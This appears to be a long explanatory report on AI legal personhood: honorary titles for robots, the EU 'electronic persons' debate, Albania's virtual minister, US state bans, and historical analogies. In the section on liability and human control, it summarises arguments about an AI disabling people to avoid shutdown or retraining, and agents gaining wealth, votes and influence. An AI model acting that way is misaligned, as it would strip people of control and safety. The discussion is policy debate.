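Since 2010, officials in several countries have given robots and chatbots titles normally held by people, and since 2022 some American states have passed laws against treating machines as persons. The titles came with almost no rights or duties. The state laws are binding, although they mostly forbid things that courts and governments had shown little sign of doing.

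### Registers, residence and citizenship

Paro is a robot in the shape of a baby seal that care homes use to calm people with dementia. In November 2010 the mayor of Nanto, the Japanese city where Paro's manufacturer is based, gave the robot a family register that named its inventor, Takanori Shibata, as its father. A family register records births, marriages and deaths, and serves as proof of Japanese nationality. Only Japanese nationals can have one, so Paro's could only be ceremonial.

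Jennifer Robertson, an anthropologist who studies robots in Japan, contrasted the robot seal's treatment with that of ethnic Koreans whose families had lived in the country for generations without a register of their own. Foreign residents had made a similar complaint in 2003, when a ward of Yokohama gave an honorary residence certificate to Tama-chan, a wild seal that had appeared in local rivers. Some painted whiskers on their faces in protest, because the residents' register excluded foreigners until 2012.

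In November 2017, Tokyo's Shibuya ward issued an honorary certificate to Shibuya Mirai, a chatbot that posed as a seven-year-old boy and exchanged messages with residents on the app LINE. The ward wanted to make local government more approachable. The certificate did not entitle the chatbot to vote or to receive public services.

A month earlier, Saudi Arabia had announced Sophia's citizenship at a technology investment conference. Liebman notes that the government has never released a document proving the citizenship, and he thinks the announcement was probably a publicity stunt. Critics compared the robot's position with that of Saudi women, who needed a male guardian's permission to exercise many rights, and of migrant workers who had no citizenship.

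Much of the criticism in Japan and Saudi Arabia was about people who lacked the status that the machine or animal had received. Someone could make this criticism and still accept that a machine might deserve a status, and might drop the complaint if those people received theirs first.

These titles have not set the precedents that Bostrom and Shulman hope for from small early concessions to AI systems. Apart from Sophia's doubtful citizenship, Liebman knows of no court or jurisdiction that has recognized a robot or AI system as a legal person. But this is weak evidence that early concessions don't set precedents, because the officials were promoting a city or a conference and nobody had to treat the machines differently afterwards.

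### Electronic persons in Europe

In February 2017 the European Parliament adopted a resolution, by 396 votes to 123, asking the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" in the long run, responsible for paying for the damage they caused. The Parliament was concerned that a robot that learns from its surroundings may injure someone even though it left the factory without a defect and its owner used it properly. The victim might then have nobody to sue. The Parliament also asked the Commission to consider other remedies, including compulsory insurance and a compensation fund.

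The resolution was not binding, since only the Commission can propose this kind of European law. It still provoked an open letter in April 2018 from more than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics. They thought the Parliament had overestimated what robots could do, and they argued that no existing model of legal status would fit. Robots with the legal status of humans would have human rights, such as the right to dignity or fair pay, and robots with the status of companies would need humans to represent and direct them. Nathalie Nevejans, a French law professor who helped organize the letter, warned that the new status would let manufacturers escape responsibility.

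The Commission left electronic persons out of its AI strategy that spring. In October 2020 the Parliament itself adopted a resolution on liability based on the premise that AI systems have no legal personality. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) describes a wider turn in official documents toward warning against treating AI as if it were human. In 2024 the European Union dealt with part of the original problem by extending product liability to software, so people injured by defective software can claim against its producer.

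The Parliament reversed its position in less than four years. But its original position was only a suggestion, and nobody had invested in it. No state had set up a register of electronic persons and no insurer had written policies for them, so none of the conditions that Pierson associates with lock-in had time to develop. Lawmakers remained interested in compensating victims and pursued this by other means once personhood had become controversial.

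### A minister in Albania

The Albanian government launched Diella in January 2025 as a virtual assistant on its public services website. That September the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented it as a member of his new cabinet. He put it in charge of public procurement and promised that tenders would be free of corruption.

Albania's constitution requires ministers to be eligible to sit in parliament, and software is not eligible. The opposition called Diella's appointment unconstitutional and said it would go to the Constitutional Court. Its deputies banged on their desks while Diella addressed parliament by video. The speech included a reply to the charge that Diella was unconstitutional because it was not human.

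The legal documents were more cautious than the speeches. The president's decree made Rama responsible for creating and running a virtual minister, so a human still held the powers and answered for their use. This weakens the constitutional objection, but it also means that Albania gave Diella less authority than the word "minister" suggests. Giving Diella the title also did not settle whether people should trust the system. In December 2025 a court ordered house arrest, on suspicion of rigging tenders, for the head of the state agency that had developed Diella.

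### Idaho and Utah

The first American law against AI personhood was mainly about other entities. In February 2022 Tammy Nichols, a Republican in the Idaho House of Representatives, introduced a bill to prevent environmental elements, AI, animals and inanimate objects from becoming persons. The first draft might have unintentionally removed personhood from humans, who are animals, and from companies, which are arguably inanimate objects. Within a week she proposed a version that referred to nonhuman animals and protected the status of companies and other bodies that Idaho already recognized.

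Nichols conceded that nobody in Idaho was campaigning for nonhuman persons and called her bill "proactive". She told senators that the agriculture industry had brought the issue to her, because it feared that personhood for animals would interfere with its business. Liebman went through recordings of the hearings and checked the examples she gave:

- She cited a tree in Georgia that had supposedly received personhood along with a house. Local tradition has it that a nineteenth-century owner deeded the tree to itself, with the land within eight feet of it. No court has ever ruled on the matter, and the deed may never have existed.
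- She described an orangutan that had arrived in Florida under an agreement to respect its personhood. An Argentine court had called the animal, Sandra, a nonhuman person, but a higher court set that part of the ruling aside. Liebman found no sign of any agreement.
- She claimed that a planned robot brothel in Texas was about to give its robots workers' rights. Houston's city council had stopped the business from opening in 2018, and Liebman regards this example as misleading too.

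Liebman calls this a moral panic, the sociologist Stanley Cohen's term for a public reaction that grossly exaggerates a threat. He runs an animal law programme and opposes the statutes, but anyone can check the recordings and examples. His study is good evidence of how sponsors argued but weaker evidence of why their colleagues agreed, since most of them voted without explaining why. The Idaho House passed the bill 50 to 17 and the Senate passed it 30 to 5. The governor signed it on 31 March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released.

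Utah's law began with a suggestion from a constituent. Its sponsor, Republican Walt Brooks, told a committee that he had laughed at the idea until he searched online and concluded that environmentalists were using personhood as a weapon. He wanted to settle what a person is before the question became as contentious as recent arguments about what a woman is. The bill passed the House 58 to 11 and the Senate 19 to 6, and the governor signed it in March 2024. Across the two states, only five Republicans voted against these bills and only three Democrats voted for them.

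Six residents spoke against Brooks's bill at its first hearing. One cited a survey in which 60 percent of Utahns supported a rights-of-nature approach to protecting the shrinking Great Salt Lake. Legislators supported the bill by more than four to one. The legislature therefore differed widely from the public on rights for the lake, though supporting rights for one lake is not the same as supporting legal personhood in general, let alone for AI.

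Utah's wording is the stricter of the two. It forbids any governmental entity, including courts, agencies and the legislature, from granting or recognizing legal personhood in eleven categories of things, among them weather and astronomical objects. It defines legal personhood as the rights and obligations of an individual or of another legal person, so a judge would have to decide whether that means all of these rights and obligations or any one of them. During the debate, Senator Michael Kennedy suggested that the legislature could still give the lake a right to keep functioning, as long as it did not call the lake a person. If he was right, Utah could also protect an AI system from deletion without repealing the ban.

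The Nonhuman Rights Project, which had brought the case for Happy the elephant, challenged the law under Utah's constitution. A trial court dismissed the suit in May 2025, finding that it could not decide the dispute, and did not rule on the constitutional arguments.

For *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, Kalantry (2025) asked both sponsors for their reasons. Nichols replied that natural rights come from the Creator and that AI personhood would undermine individual accountability and cause confusion in contracts. Brooks expected AI to acquire humanlike features but did not think this would make it a person. Kalantry finds that both states base personhood on human genetics, which also explains why their criminal law treats an embryo as a human being. Genetics cannot explain why companies are persons, so both statutes leave corporate personhood unchanged. We should be careful with Nichols's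 account of her motives because AI was a much bigger political issue when she gave it than when she wrote the bill.

### Two laws or four

Published counts of the laws in force range from two to four. Liebman counts Idaho and Utah. *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (Heather Alexander and Lucius Caviola, AI Frontiers, 2026) adds North Dakota and Tennessee.

Lawyers disagree about whether North Dakota's 2023 law counts as a ban on AI personhood. The original bill would have prohibited personhood for AI, animals, the environment, corporations and governmental entities, but before passing it, legislators replaced the prohibition with a general definition of "person" for use in reading the state's other laws. Liebman does not count the law because such a definition does not stop anyone from granting personhood. Those who do count it can reply that a definition omitting AI has much the same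 effect when a judge applies a statute.

Bloomberg Law's *US States Target AI With a Medley of Regulatory Measures* (2023) described the law as a ban and quoted its sponsor, Cole Christensen, on how fast AI had advanced in the previous year. Another Bloomberg Law article, *Conspiracy Theories Give a Boost to State Efforts to Tackle AI* (2023), traced the law to fears that digital systems would replace human government. Neither motive was prominent in Idaho a year earlier.

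Some lists omit Tennessee, mostly because of when they were written. Articles from the spring of 2026 still described its bill as pending, but Alexander and Caviola counted it as law by 1 September. They describe all four laws as broadly banning AI from holding rights.

### Copied texts and bills about AI alone

Alexander and Caviola also worked with Austin Smith on a report that covers bills as well as laws. Its summary, *Can AI be conscious in Ohio?*, counts twelve states that have considered such measures since 2022. Many of the bills share nearly identical text, and the report finds ample evidence of coordination between states. Almost nobody has organized against the bills.

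Washington's bill made AI part of a dispute over a river's legal rights. In November 2024 voters in the city of Everett gave the Snohomish River legal rights. Three months later Hunter Abell, a Republican legislator, proposed the bill, which would outlaw such rights throughout the state. Tony Rost, who runs the organization The Harder Problem, points out in The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* that bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri repeat Utah's eleven categories and its definitions.

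The later bills share a list that includes atmospheric gases and astronomical objects. Similar legislatures may well have reached similar conclusions independently, but they are unlikely to have come up with the same list. The first laws therefore influenced the wording of later proposals, which fits Pierson's account of path dependence. This doesn't show that they made later bills more likely to pass, and by September 2026 none of these three states had enacted its copy.

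Since 2025, sponsors have increasingly written bills about AI alone. Unlike Idaho's, these bills make claims about what AI is as well as about its legal position. The Missouri House's *AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act* would declare AI systems non-sentient for all purposes of state law and forbid anyone to marry one. The Senate version would also stop an AI system from owning property or managing a company, and make its owner or user responsible for any harm it caused.

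At a hearing in March 2026, Mike Moon, the bill's Senate sponsor, said he had tried an AI companion that never told him he was wrong. A clinical psychologist supported the bill. According to KBIA's *Missouri legislators are concerned about artificial intelligence, want regulations* (2026), opponents included the state's Chamber of Commerce, which complained that unclear definitions would lead to lawsuits and drive investment away. The report mentions no objections on behalf of the machines.

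Ohio's House Bill 469, which would deny that any AI system has consciousness or self-awareness, has attracted the most attention, including a monologue by the comedian Stephen Colbert. Its sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, chairs the House technology committee. *Ohio House Bill 469*, a commentary on the text, shows that the bill's definition of AI covers any software that can simulate humanlike cognitive functions, whether or not people call it artificial general intelligence (AI that matches humans across most tasks). The bill would therefore also cover future systems, however different they were from today's chatbots.

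Claggett's reasons concern theology and liability. He has said that only humans bear the image of God, and that a donkey able to speak would still not be human. AI Humanist's *What is a person?* reports that he also wants to prevent people from escaping blame by saying that the AI did it. The directors of the Laboratory for the Future of Citizenship, writing in News From The States' *Ohio's AI personhood ban risks outlawing future*, accept his point about the donkey but object that a legislature should not decide whether a being made of metal and silicon can have feelings. Trau's *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends* (2026) reported in November that the state still had no substantial AI regulation and would probably not pass any before the legislature's December deadline.

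In January 2026 Cody Maynard, an Oklahoma Republican, proposed a bill to deny personhood to AI, which he thought should have no more rights than a hammer. He mentioned people trying to marry AI companions, and children who had harmed themselves after talking to chatbots. His main example, in Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026), was a company that blames a crash on its self-driving car's software. The House passed the bill 94 to 2 in March. Republicans held about 80 of the 101 seats, so at least a dozen Democrats must have voted for it.

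The bill had not become law by September, when Alexander and Caviola listed the states with such laws. Eger (2026), in *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order*, reported in June that most of the state's AI bills had stalled during the session, after President Trump issued an executive order discouraging state regulation of AI. The near-unanimous House vote is therefore weak evidence of how much legislators were willing to do to enact the bill.

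Opposition to AI personhood is also becoming less partisan. James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, reports that Adrielle Camuel, a Democrat, is introducing a bill to confirm that AI is not a person and cannot be used to avoid criminal liability. Liebman attributes the votes in Idaho and Utah to conservative resistance to expanding moral and legal concern. That explanation fits bills about animals and rivers better than bills about AI, which appeal to people who distrust technology companies.

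A New York law of October 2026 bars chatbots from presenting themselves to minors as alive or as having emotions. The law leaves open whether an AI system could ever have emotions, so legislators would not need to revise their view of consciousness if the science changed. It also addresses children's attachment to chatbots more directly than a ban on AI personhood, which does not change what a chatbot says to a child.

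### Liability and human control

The sponsors' strongest argument concerns liability. Kalantry agrees with them that AI should not be a legal person at present, although she rejects their genetic reasoning. Companies protect their investors from most claims, and an AI system with legal personhood might protect its developer in the same way. Suppose a firm registers each of its delivery robots as a separate person with $50,000 of insurance, and one causes a $400,000 injury. If the victim can sue only the robot, the firm has shifted $350,000 of the loss to the victim.

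A legislature could require more insurance, but Kalantry replies that nobody yet knows how much harm these systems can cause. Courts can sometimes make a company's owners pay its debts, but rarely do. She also doubts that developers need protection to keep innovating, since they are already moving quickly with enormous funding.

The argument shows why a state should not make AI systems persons and release their developers from liability, but not why it needs a statute against personhood. Idaho's and Utah's laws do not assign liability when an AI system causes harm. California has dealt with the sponsors' main worry by forbidding defendants to argue that an AI system acted autonomously, without taking a position on what AI is. Courts can also deny AI a particular status under existing law, without a general ban. In 2025 a federal appeals court held that an AI system could not be the author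 of a work under the Copyright Act.

*Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* (2026), published by the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, argues that companies already come close to claiming personhood for AI when they invoke freedom of speech in response to lawsuits over chatbots. But a company can base this defense on its own rights or its users' rights, so a ban on AI personhood would not obviously defeat it.

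Granting AI agents legal status could also weaken human control. An agent that could own property and run companies might accumulate wealth and political influence at people's expense. A developer could also copy an agent thousands of times and, if each copy had a vote, might win an election. Alexander and Caviola take these risks seriously but recommend narrower bans, such as barring AI systems from voting or from using bank accounts and the stock market. They add that a sufficiently powerful system might gain control of resources with or without legal status.

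Salib and Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that giving AI systems some rights would make people safer. They imagine a highly capable AI system whose goals conflict with ours. If people can switch it off or retrain it whenever they like, it has a reason to disable them first. People who expect this have a reason to act even sooner. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, though both would be better off at peace. Rights to make contracts and own property could change this by allowing the two sides to make many small, mutually beneficial exchanges. Whichever side attacked would lose the benefits of all future exchanges.

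This depends on the system having lasting goals and believing that human courts would enforce its contracts. Today's chatbots may meet neither condition, and Alexander and Caviola agree that the large language models behind them should probably not be persons. A general ban would still rule out the kind of law that Salib and Goldstein want for later systems. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) takes a position between the two, holding that the law would need a procedure for recognizing an AI person if one emerged, but that people would keep a right to protection from that AI.

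### The case for leaving the question open

Rost objects that legislatures have permanently answered a scientific question that still divides scientists. He cites a survey of 582 AI researchers, whose median estimate was a 25 to 30 percent chance that AI systems would have some form of inner experience within a decade. He accepts that no current system is a strong candidate for consciousness, but he objects that none of the laws expires or requires a review in case that changes.

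Smith, Caviola and Alexander separate the question of AI consciousness from that of AI personhood, while the newer bills combine them. They consider it especially unwise to declare that AI cannot be conscious, since a vote cannot make this true. They are unsure which policy on personhood is best and want legislators to avoid lasting commitments for now.

Supporters of a ban would lose little in the short run by waiting. AI systems have no legal rights unless somebody grants them, and *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* cites a 2021 survey of American court decisions that found little support among judges for expanding legal personality. This lack of support also weakens the case against the bans, since for now judges show little interest in doing what the bans forbid. The harm an early ban could do therefore depends largely on how easily a later legislature could repeal it.

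### How hard repeal would be

The Idaho and Utah provisions are ordinary statutes, so formally a majority in each chamber and the governor's signature would be enough to repeal them. Utah's law lists the legislature among the bodies that may not grant personhood, but an ordinary statute cannot bind a later legislature, which could repeal the ban or pass a law that overrides it. Courts, agencies and local governments can do neither, although new legal persons have often depended on judges, as litigation over companies and rivers shows.

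The practical obstacles are harder to judge. An AI system cannot vote or donate to a campaign, and a legislator who proposed repeal would invite the same jokes about robot marriage that helped publicize the bans. In Idaho and Utah, the AI provision is also part of a law that farmers and developers value for other reasons. A legislature could delete only the reference to AI, but opponents might see this as the first step towards rights for animals.

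Rost compares the statutes to the Dickey Amendment of 1996, in which Congress barred the Centers for Disease Control from using certain funds to promote gun control. The amendment did not forbid research on gun violence, but funding for that research fell by 96 percent and remained low for more than two decades. Rost fears that officials will likewise treat the question of AI's inner states as closed. The comparison is imperfect because Congress also took away the money the agency had been spending on this research, so the amendment's wording alone did not cause the decline.

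The Dickey Amendment also weakens the case for Rost's main remedy, which is to have bans like Oklahoma's expire after ten years unless legislators renew them. The amendment was a clause in an annual spending law, and Congress renewed it year after year. An expiry date makes legislators vote again without requiring them to look at new evidence, and they may renew the ban routinely if its original supporters are still in power.

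Another of Rost's proposals deals with this better. A review would be mandatory if a body such as the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, found that knowledge of AI's mental states had changed materially. He points to Britain's standing committee on animal sentience as a model. The British law of 2022 lists the animals it covers but lets a minister add further invertebrates by regulation. A similar power in an American statute would let officials exempt a particular kind of AI system without reopening the whole law.

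Businesses may press for repeal before anyone worried about AI's welfare does. Liebman cites a 2024 article by Linda Halsey, who argued that Idaho should drop its ban because it conflicts with the legal personhood of companies that AI operates. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern had earlier proposed a way to create such a company. Its human members would sign an agreement that put software in charge, and then leave. Alexander and Caviola note that the existing bans do not address whether a non-person may run a company, although Missouri's Senate bill would forbid it. If firms came to rely on AI-run companies, a ban that hindered them would gain wealthy opponents, as deodands did once juries began to charge railways for fatal accidents.

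## Histories of technologies: cars, genetically modified food, IVF and industrial robots

In the 1920s American carmakers faced a harder problem than the railways had with deodands, because many city people thought fast cars did not belong in the street. Within about ten years that view was unusual. Europe still restricts genetically modified food, which Americans eat every day. IVF won approval quickly, while some early rules on embryo research have lasted for decades. Factory robots met little public resistance, but Japan adopted them much faster than the United States, where they began.

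Four cases cannot settle much, because each outcome has several plausible causes and whoever picks the cases already knows how they ended. Conflict is also better documented than quiet acceptance, so a list of famous technologies probably overstates how often new ones meet hostility. Cars, soya beans and IVF embryos are not agents, and people who objected to them were often objecting to drivers, companies or doctors. Even the early industrial robots only repeated programmed movements. These histories are better evidence of how first responses and first rules change than of whether people will ever give a machine moral consideration.

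| Technology | Arrival | First response | First rules | What lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars in American cities | Slow from the 1890s, very fast after 1910 | Anger at drivers | City speed limits of about 10 mph | The rules that replaced the first ones |
| Genetically modified food in Europe | Sudden, from 1996 | Growing opposition | A halt to new approvals | Strict rules for most such crops |
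| Genetically modified food in the United States | Sudden, from 1996 | Little notice | Existing food and farm law | Wide use |
| IVF | One birth in 1978, then slow growth | Disputed, but mostly approval by August 1978 | Limits on embryo research and its funding | Both the approval and the limits |
| Industrial robots | One machine in 1961, then decades of growth | Little public resistance | Fences and training, from the 1980s | Separation from workers, now loosening |

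### Cars in American cities

Peter Norton's *Street Rivals* (2007) traces how Americans changed their minds about who belonged in the street. In 1910 children played there and pedestrians crossed wherever they liked. Most people, including many motorists, blamed anyone who drove faster than a horse for any harm that followed. Early speed limits reflected this view. The median state limit in cities was ten miles an hour in 1906, and by 1919 Indiana had raised its limit only from eight to ten. Most judges defended pedestrians' right to the roadway, and juries tended to make the car's owner pay, whoever was at fault.

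American hostility to cars grew with the number of deaths in the 1920s, even though cars were becoming familiar and a reaction to novelty should have weakened. Americans owned about 8 million passenger cars in 1920 and 23 million in 1929. In *The Modern Moloch*, an episode of the podcast *99% Invisible*, Norton estimates that motor vehicles were killing 17,000 to 18,000 people a year by 1923, three-quarters of them pedestrians. Safety parades included floats that showed cars as demons, and bereaved parents dedicated monuments to children who had died in the street.

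In June 1922, according to Cincinnati Magazine's *How Automobiles Chased Cincinnati's Pedestrians Onto the Sidewalks*, a committee chaired by a local attorney began campaigning to require a governor, a device limiting a car's speed to 25 miles an hour, on every car in the city. About 42,000 people, more than a tenth of the population, signed the petitions. The local car trade paid for a large campaign against the measure, and in November 1923 voters rejected it by about seven to one. Signing a petition takes little effort, so the signatures may have exaggerated the support. But police chiefs also took the idea seriously. When a magazine surveyed them a few years later, 318 favoured governors and 161 opposed them.

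Norton argues that this scare, more than any other event, taught carmakers, dealers and motor clubs that they had to change what people thought streets were for. They used an existing insult, "jaywalker". A "jay" was a country bumpkin, and a jaywalker was someone who did not know how to walk in a city. Laws alone had achieved little. Kansas City began arresting jaywalkers in 1912, according to Bunk's *Peter Norton*, but police there relaxed enforcement after pedestrians resisted, in one case by hitting officers with their parasols.

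Ridicule worked better. Boy Scouts handed out cards telling people they were jaywalking, and in a New York parade a slow-moving Model T repeatedly bumped a clown who played the jaywalker. In Los Angeles, the motor club persuaded the city to delay enforcing its strict 1925 traffic code until a publicity campaign had prepared the public. Police then blew whistles at offenders, most of whom went back to the kerb in front of an amused crowd. Other cities copied the code.

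The car industry also tried to influence newspaper coverage. Its main trade association supplied reporters with blank accident forms, collected the completed ones and sent back its own statistics on who was to blame. Before any forms came back, the official in charge had announced that pedestrians were usually at fault. Five big newspapers used "jaywalker" or a related word in 124 articles in 1924, compared with 119 in all the years up to 1922. Critics tried to popularize "jay driver", but no comparable organization supported them.

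Norton has excellent evidence that the industry set out to change opinion, but it is harder to establish how much of the change the industry caused, because each year more voters and newspaper readers owned cars. He concedes that friendly newspaper coverage in Los Angeles may simply have matched readers' sympathies. Great Britain never made jaywalking a general offence, yet its busy streets also became places for cars. Drivers everywhere could frighten people off the road, and the American campaign may have hastened and legitimized a change that would have come anyway.

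The first response to cars therefore gave way to an arrangement that lasted. Schools taught children to keep out of the road, and engineers built streets on the assumption that they would. Pierson tells historians to look for mechanisms of reproduction like these. Since 2020 Virginia, California and New York City have relaxed their jaywalking rules, and since 2024 the European Union has required new cars to have a speed-assistance system, which drivers can override. Changing the rules against jaywalking has been much easier than changing streets designed for cars.

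### Genetically modified food

Farmers planted 4 million acres of genetically modified (GM) crops worldwide in 1996 and more than 100 million in 2000, according to *More than a Food Fight* in Issues in Science and Technology. Many of these plants carried a bacterial gene that let them survive a weedkiller or kill insects. After long debate, American regulators had already decided to regulate GM crops largely under existing law. By 2000, more than half of the country's soya came from GM seed.

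The same crops reached Europe months after a food safety crisis. In March 1996 British ministers admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE, or mad cow disease, after years of assurances that beef was safe. Shipments of American soya arrived that autumn with GM and ordinary beans mixed together, and shoppers could not tell which products contained GM soya.

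Gaskell (2000), in *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union*, compares surveys of Europeans from 1996 and 1999, the later one with 16,082 respondents. He sorted people by whether they found GM food useful, risky, morally acceptable and worth encouraging. Among the "decided public", people whose four answers fitted one of three common patterns, opponents rose from 39 to 53 percent and supporters of all kinds fell from 61 to 47 percent. Among everyone surveyed, support fell much more than opposition rose, with supporters falling from 32 to 21 percent and opponents rising from 20 to 24 percent. The remaining respondents, who skipped a question or gave less common combinations of answers, grew from 48 to 55 percent.

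British shops made the withdrawal worse. One supermarket chain, whose chief executive belonged to Greenpeace, promised to sell nothing with GM ingredients, and competitors followed to protect their sales. People in Gaskell's focus groups took these decisions as confirmation that they had been eating something unsafe. Birks (2000), in *GM Foods*, describes how a technology with some 20 years of research behind it came to a sudden halt, and how sensational British headlines peaked over ten days in February 1999. This looks like increasing returns, because each withdrawal gave shoppers a reason to worry and other shops a reason to withdraw.

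BSE cannot be the main reason why some Europeans objected to GM food so much more than others, although many writers use it to explain the difference between Europe and the United States. The Wilson Quarterly's *Regulating 'Frankenfoods'*, for example, reports a scholar's view that Europeans had lost confidence in science because of events unconnected with genetic engineering. Britain had by far the most BSE, yet Gaskell's figures show that 53 percent of its decided public opposed GM food, the same as in the European Union as a whole. Opposition reached 70 percent in Austria and 81 percent in Greece, though neither country had yet found the disease in its own cattle. Gaskell suggests that an intense national campaign may explain the Greek result. BSE may still have mattered in these countries, since fear of British beef could cross borders.

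Industry interests also differed. Diahanna Lynch and David Vogel, whose work Just Food summarized, cite estimates of 485 biotechnology companies with 39,000 employees in the European Union and about 1,300 with 153,000 employees in the United States. They also think BSE opened a "political window" for opponents of GM food. Their paper *The Regulation of GMOs in Europe and the United States* places the GM food dispute within a broader change in how European politics dealt with risk. If that is right, Europe would probably have been wary of other new technologies in those years, and its response to the first GM crops was partly a result of this persistent approach to risk.

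European governments stopped approving new GM crops after October 1998, and in June 1999 several declared they would keep blocking approvals. The halt lasted until 2004, by which time the European Union had adopted strict rules on safety assessment, labelling and tracing. In 2018 its highest court held that these rules also covered plants made with newer gene-editing methods, which can alter a plant's own genes without adding any from another species.

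The rules lasted more than two decades before legislators loosened them. In June 2026 the European Parliament voted by 431 to 201 for a new law on gene-edited plants, as Food Ingredients First's *NGT update* (2026) reports. The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* explains that the law creates two categories. Plants with only a few changes, of a kind conventional breeding could also have produced, will count as conventional once officials have verified them, though their seed bags must still carry a label. Plants with more complex changes stay under the old rules, and governments can still ban their cultivation. The law applies two years after it enters into force, so the old rules govern all GM and gene-edited plants until at least mid-2028.

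Changing interests help to explain the reform. Thirty organizations from across the European food industry, including farmers' groups, supported the new law, and the European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) promotes it as a way to obtain plants that resist pests and a changing climate. But they do not explain the form the reform took, because legislators were still using categories shaped by the first response thirty years earlier. They kept the original category and made an exception for some new plants, which are regulated more lightly. They excluded from that exception any plant that tolerates weedkiller or produces an insecticide, however small the genetic change. Those were the traits of the crops that had caused controversy in the 1990s.

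American acceptance has been just as durable, although it owes more to inattention than to enthusiasm. Choi's *Americans unsure about GM foods* describes a Rutgers University survey that found low awareness and falling support, mainly because more people were unsure. Approval often rose considerably when interviewers mentioned a benefit. In 2015 a researcher at the Cultural Cognition Project argued that press reports of an anxious public were wrong, since 70 to 80 percent of the food in American supermarkets contained GM ingredients and people kept buying it. Buying is weak evidence of approval when most products contain the ingredients and few shoppers know it. Still, this kind of everyday acceptance makes a later ban expensive.

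### IVF and the 14-day limit

In vitro fertilization (IVF) means fertilizing an egg outside the body and transferring the resulting embryo to the womb. In 1969, the British researcher Robert Edwards and his colleagues reported fertilizing human eggs outside the body. The first IVF baby, Louise Brown, was born in July 1978. The number of IVF births then grew gradually. Kiefer, in *Gallup Brain*, counts somewhat more than a million worldwide in the first 25 years.

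People who expect the public to get used to new biotechnology often cite IVF. Reason's *From Yuck to Yippee* contrasts a 1969 poll, in which most Americans thought test-tube babies were "against God's will", with a Gallup poll from August 1978, a month after the first IVF birth, in which 60 percent approved of IVF. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Happy Birthday Louise* calls this rewriting history, because the public was already fascinated and approving in 1978. Reason is a libertarian magazine and the Center is critical of human genetic engineering, so both have a stake in whether early objections fade.

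The two accounts conflict less than they appear to, because one begins in 1969 and the other in 1978. The polls also used different questions. Someone can think a procedure is against God's will and still want it for a daughter who cannot conceive. The Conversation's *Scared of CRISPR* reports that 53 percent of respondents in the 1978 poll said they would be willing to try IVF if they could not have a child. Showing that hostility had faded would require asking the same question at several dates.

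*Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology* finds that Australian support for IVF for infertile married couples rose from 77 percent in 1981 to 86 percent in 2001. Most Australians approved from the start, and familiarity may have persuaded some of the others.

Between 1969 and 1978, IVF went from an alarming prospect to a procedure that had produced a healthy baby, Louise Brown, and grateful parents. Supporters used her birth to make their case. Dow's *Looking into the Test Tube* examines a British television documentary, broadcast when she was six weeks old, whose producer wanted to persuade viewers that IVF was morally acceptable. The film came too late to explain the American poll. The visible benefit of a healthy baby is a more likely explanation, and it would also help explain why GM food was received differently. Gaskell found that Europeans supported genetic engineering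 for medicines but opposed it in food, and that they would accept some risk if they saw a use for the product. The first GM crops mainly benefited farmers and seed companies.

The public accepted IVF within weeks of the first birth, but American restrictions on research funding lasted for decades. In the 1970s, before that birth, the American government imposed a moratorium on federal funding for IVF research. In 1996 Congress added a clause, sponsored by Jay Dickey, to an annual spending law, barring federal money for any research that destroys embryos, and it kept renewing the clause. American IVF therefore developed mostly in private clinics.

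Britain chose to regulate IVF and embryo research. In 1982 the government asked a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to consider both. In its 1984 report, the committee recommended that scientists should not keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilization. At about that point a line of cells called the primitive streak appears, after which the embryo can no longer split into twins. Three of the 16 members opposed all research on embryos. The majority wanted research to continue within a limit that the public could trust and inspectors could check.

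The recommendation nearly failed in 1985, when a bill to ban embryo research won a first vote in the House of Commons by 238 to 66. The bill's opponents stopped it only by using up the available time. Scientists and patients then formed a campaign group, invited politicians to meet families affected by inherited disease, and promoted the word "pre-embryo" for the first 14 days. Critics thought the term was a trick to make research sound harmless. In 1990 the Commons voted by 364 to 193 to allow research, and the 14-day limit became law. As with jaywalking, an organized group reversed an early response partly by changing the vocabulary, but this time Parliament debated the matter openly and the group accepted a binding restriction.

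Many other countries adopted the same limit. It lasted partly because it hardly restricted scientists, since for decades nobody could keep an embryo alive in the laboratory for that long. In 2016 two teams reached 12 and 13 days and stopped because of the limit. Pressure to change it soon followed. In 2021 the main international society of stem cell researchers dropped its blanket opposition to longer experiments, and in November 2024 the British regulator backed an extension to 28 days, which would need a new Act of Parliament.

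Deodands had lasted for a similar reason. A rule's age alone is poor evidence of lock-in, because the rule may have had no serious opponents for most of its existence. The statutes against AI personhood currently have no serious opponents.

The 14-day limit on embryo research is the closest of these rules to a decision about moral status. The committee could not agree on what an embryo is owed, so Warnock looked for a clear line that people with different views could accept. She later pointed out that everyone can count to 14. Nobody has found a feature of AI systems that is as easy to count.

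### Industrial robots in the United States and Japan

The word "robot" comes from *R.U.R.*, a play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek that opened in Prague in 1921. His brother Josef suggested the word, from the Czech *robota*, meaning forced labour. The robots in the play are artificial people made of living matter. A campaigner for their rights visits the factory that makes them, and the robots later rise up and kill almost everyone. By the time engineers built the first commercial factory robot, the public had known this story of robot rebellion for forty years.

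That robot, the Unimate, was a single mechanical arm. In 1961 General Motors put one to work in New Jersey, lifting hot metal parts out of a casting machine. It did an unpleasant job where the public could not see it, and it caused little alarm. In 1966 a Unimate appeared on *The Tonight Show*, where it putted a golf ball and poured a beer. American managers were less impressed, because robots were expensive compared with workers. The manufacturer did not make a profit until 1975.

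Japanese companies took more interest. Joseph Engelberger, who ran the company that made the Unimate, lectured to hundreds of engineers and executives in Japan in 1967. Kawasaki bought a licence the following year and began producing the machines in 1969. By the early 1980s Japan had several times as many industrial robots as the United States, even excluding the simplest machines, which only the Japanese counted as robots.

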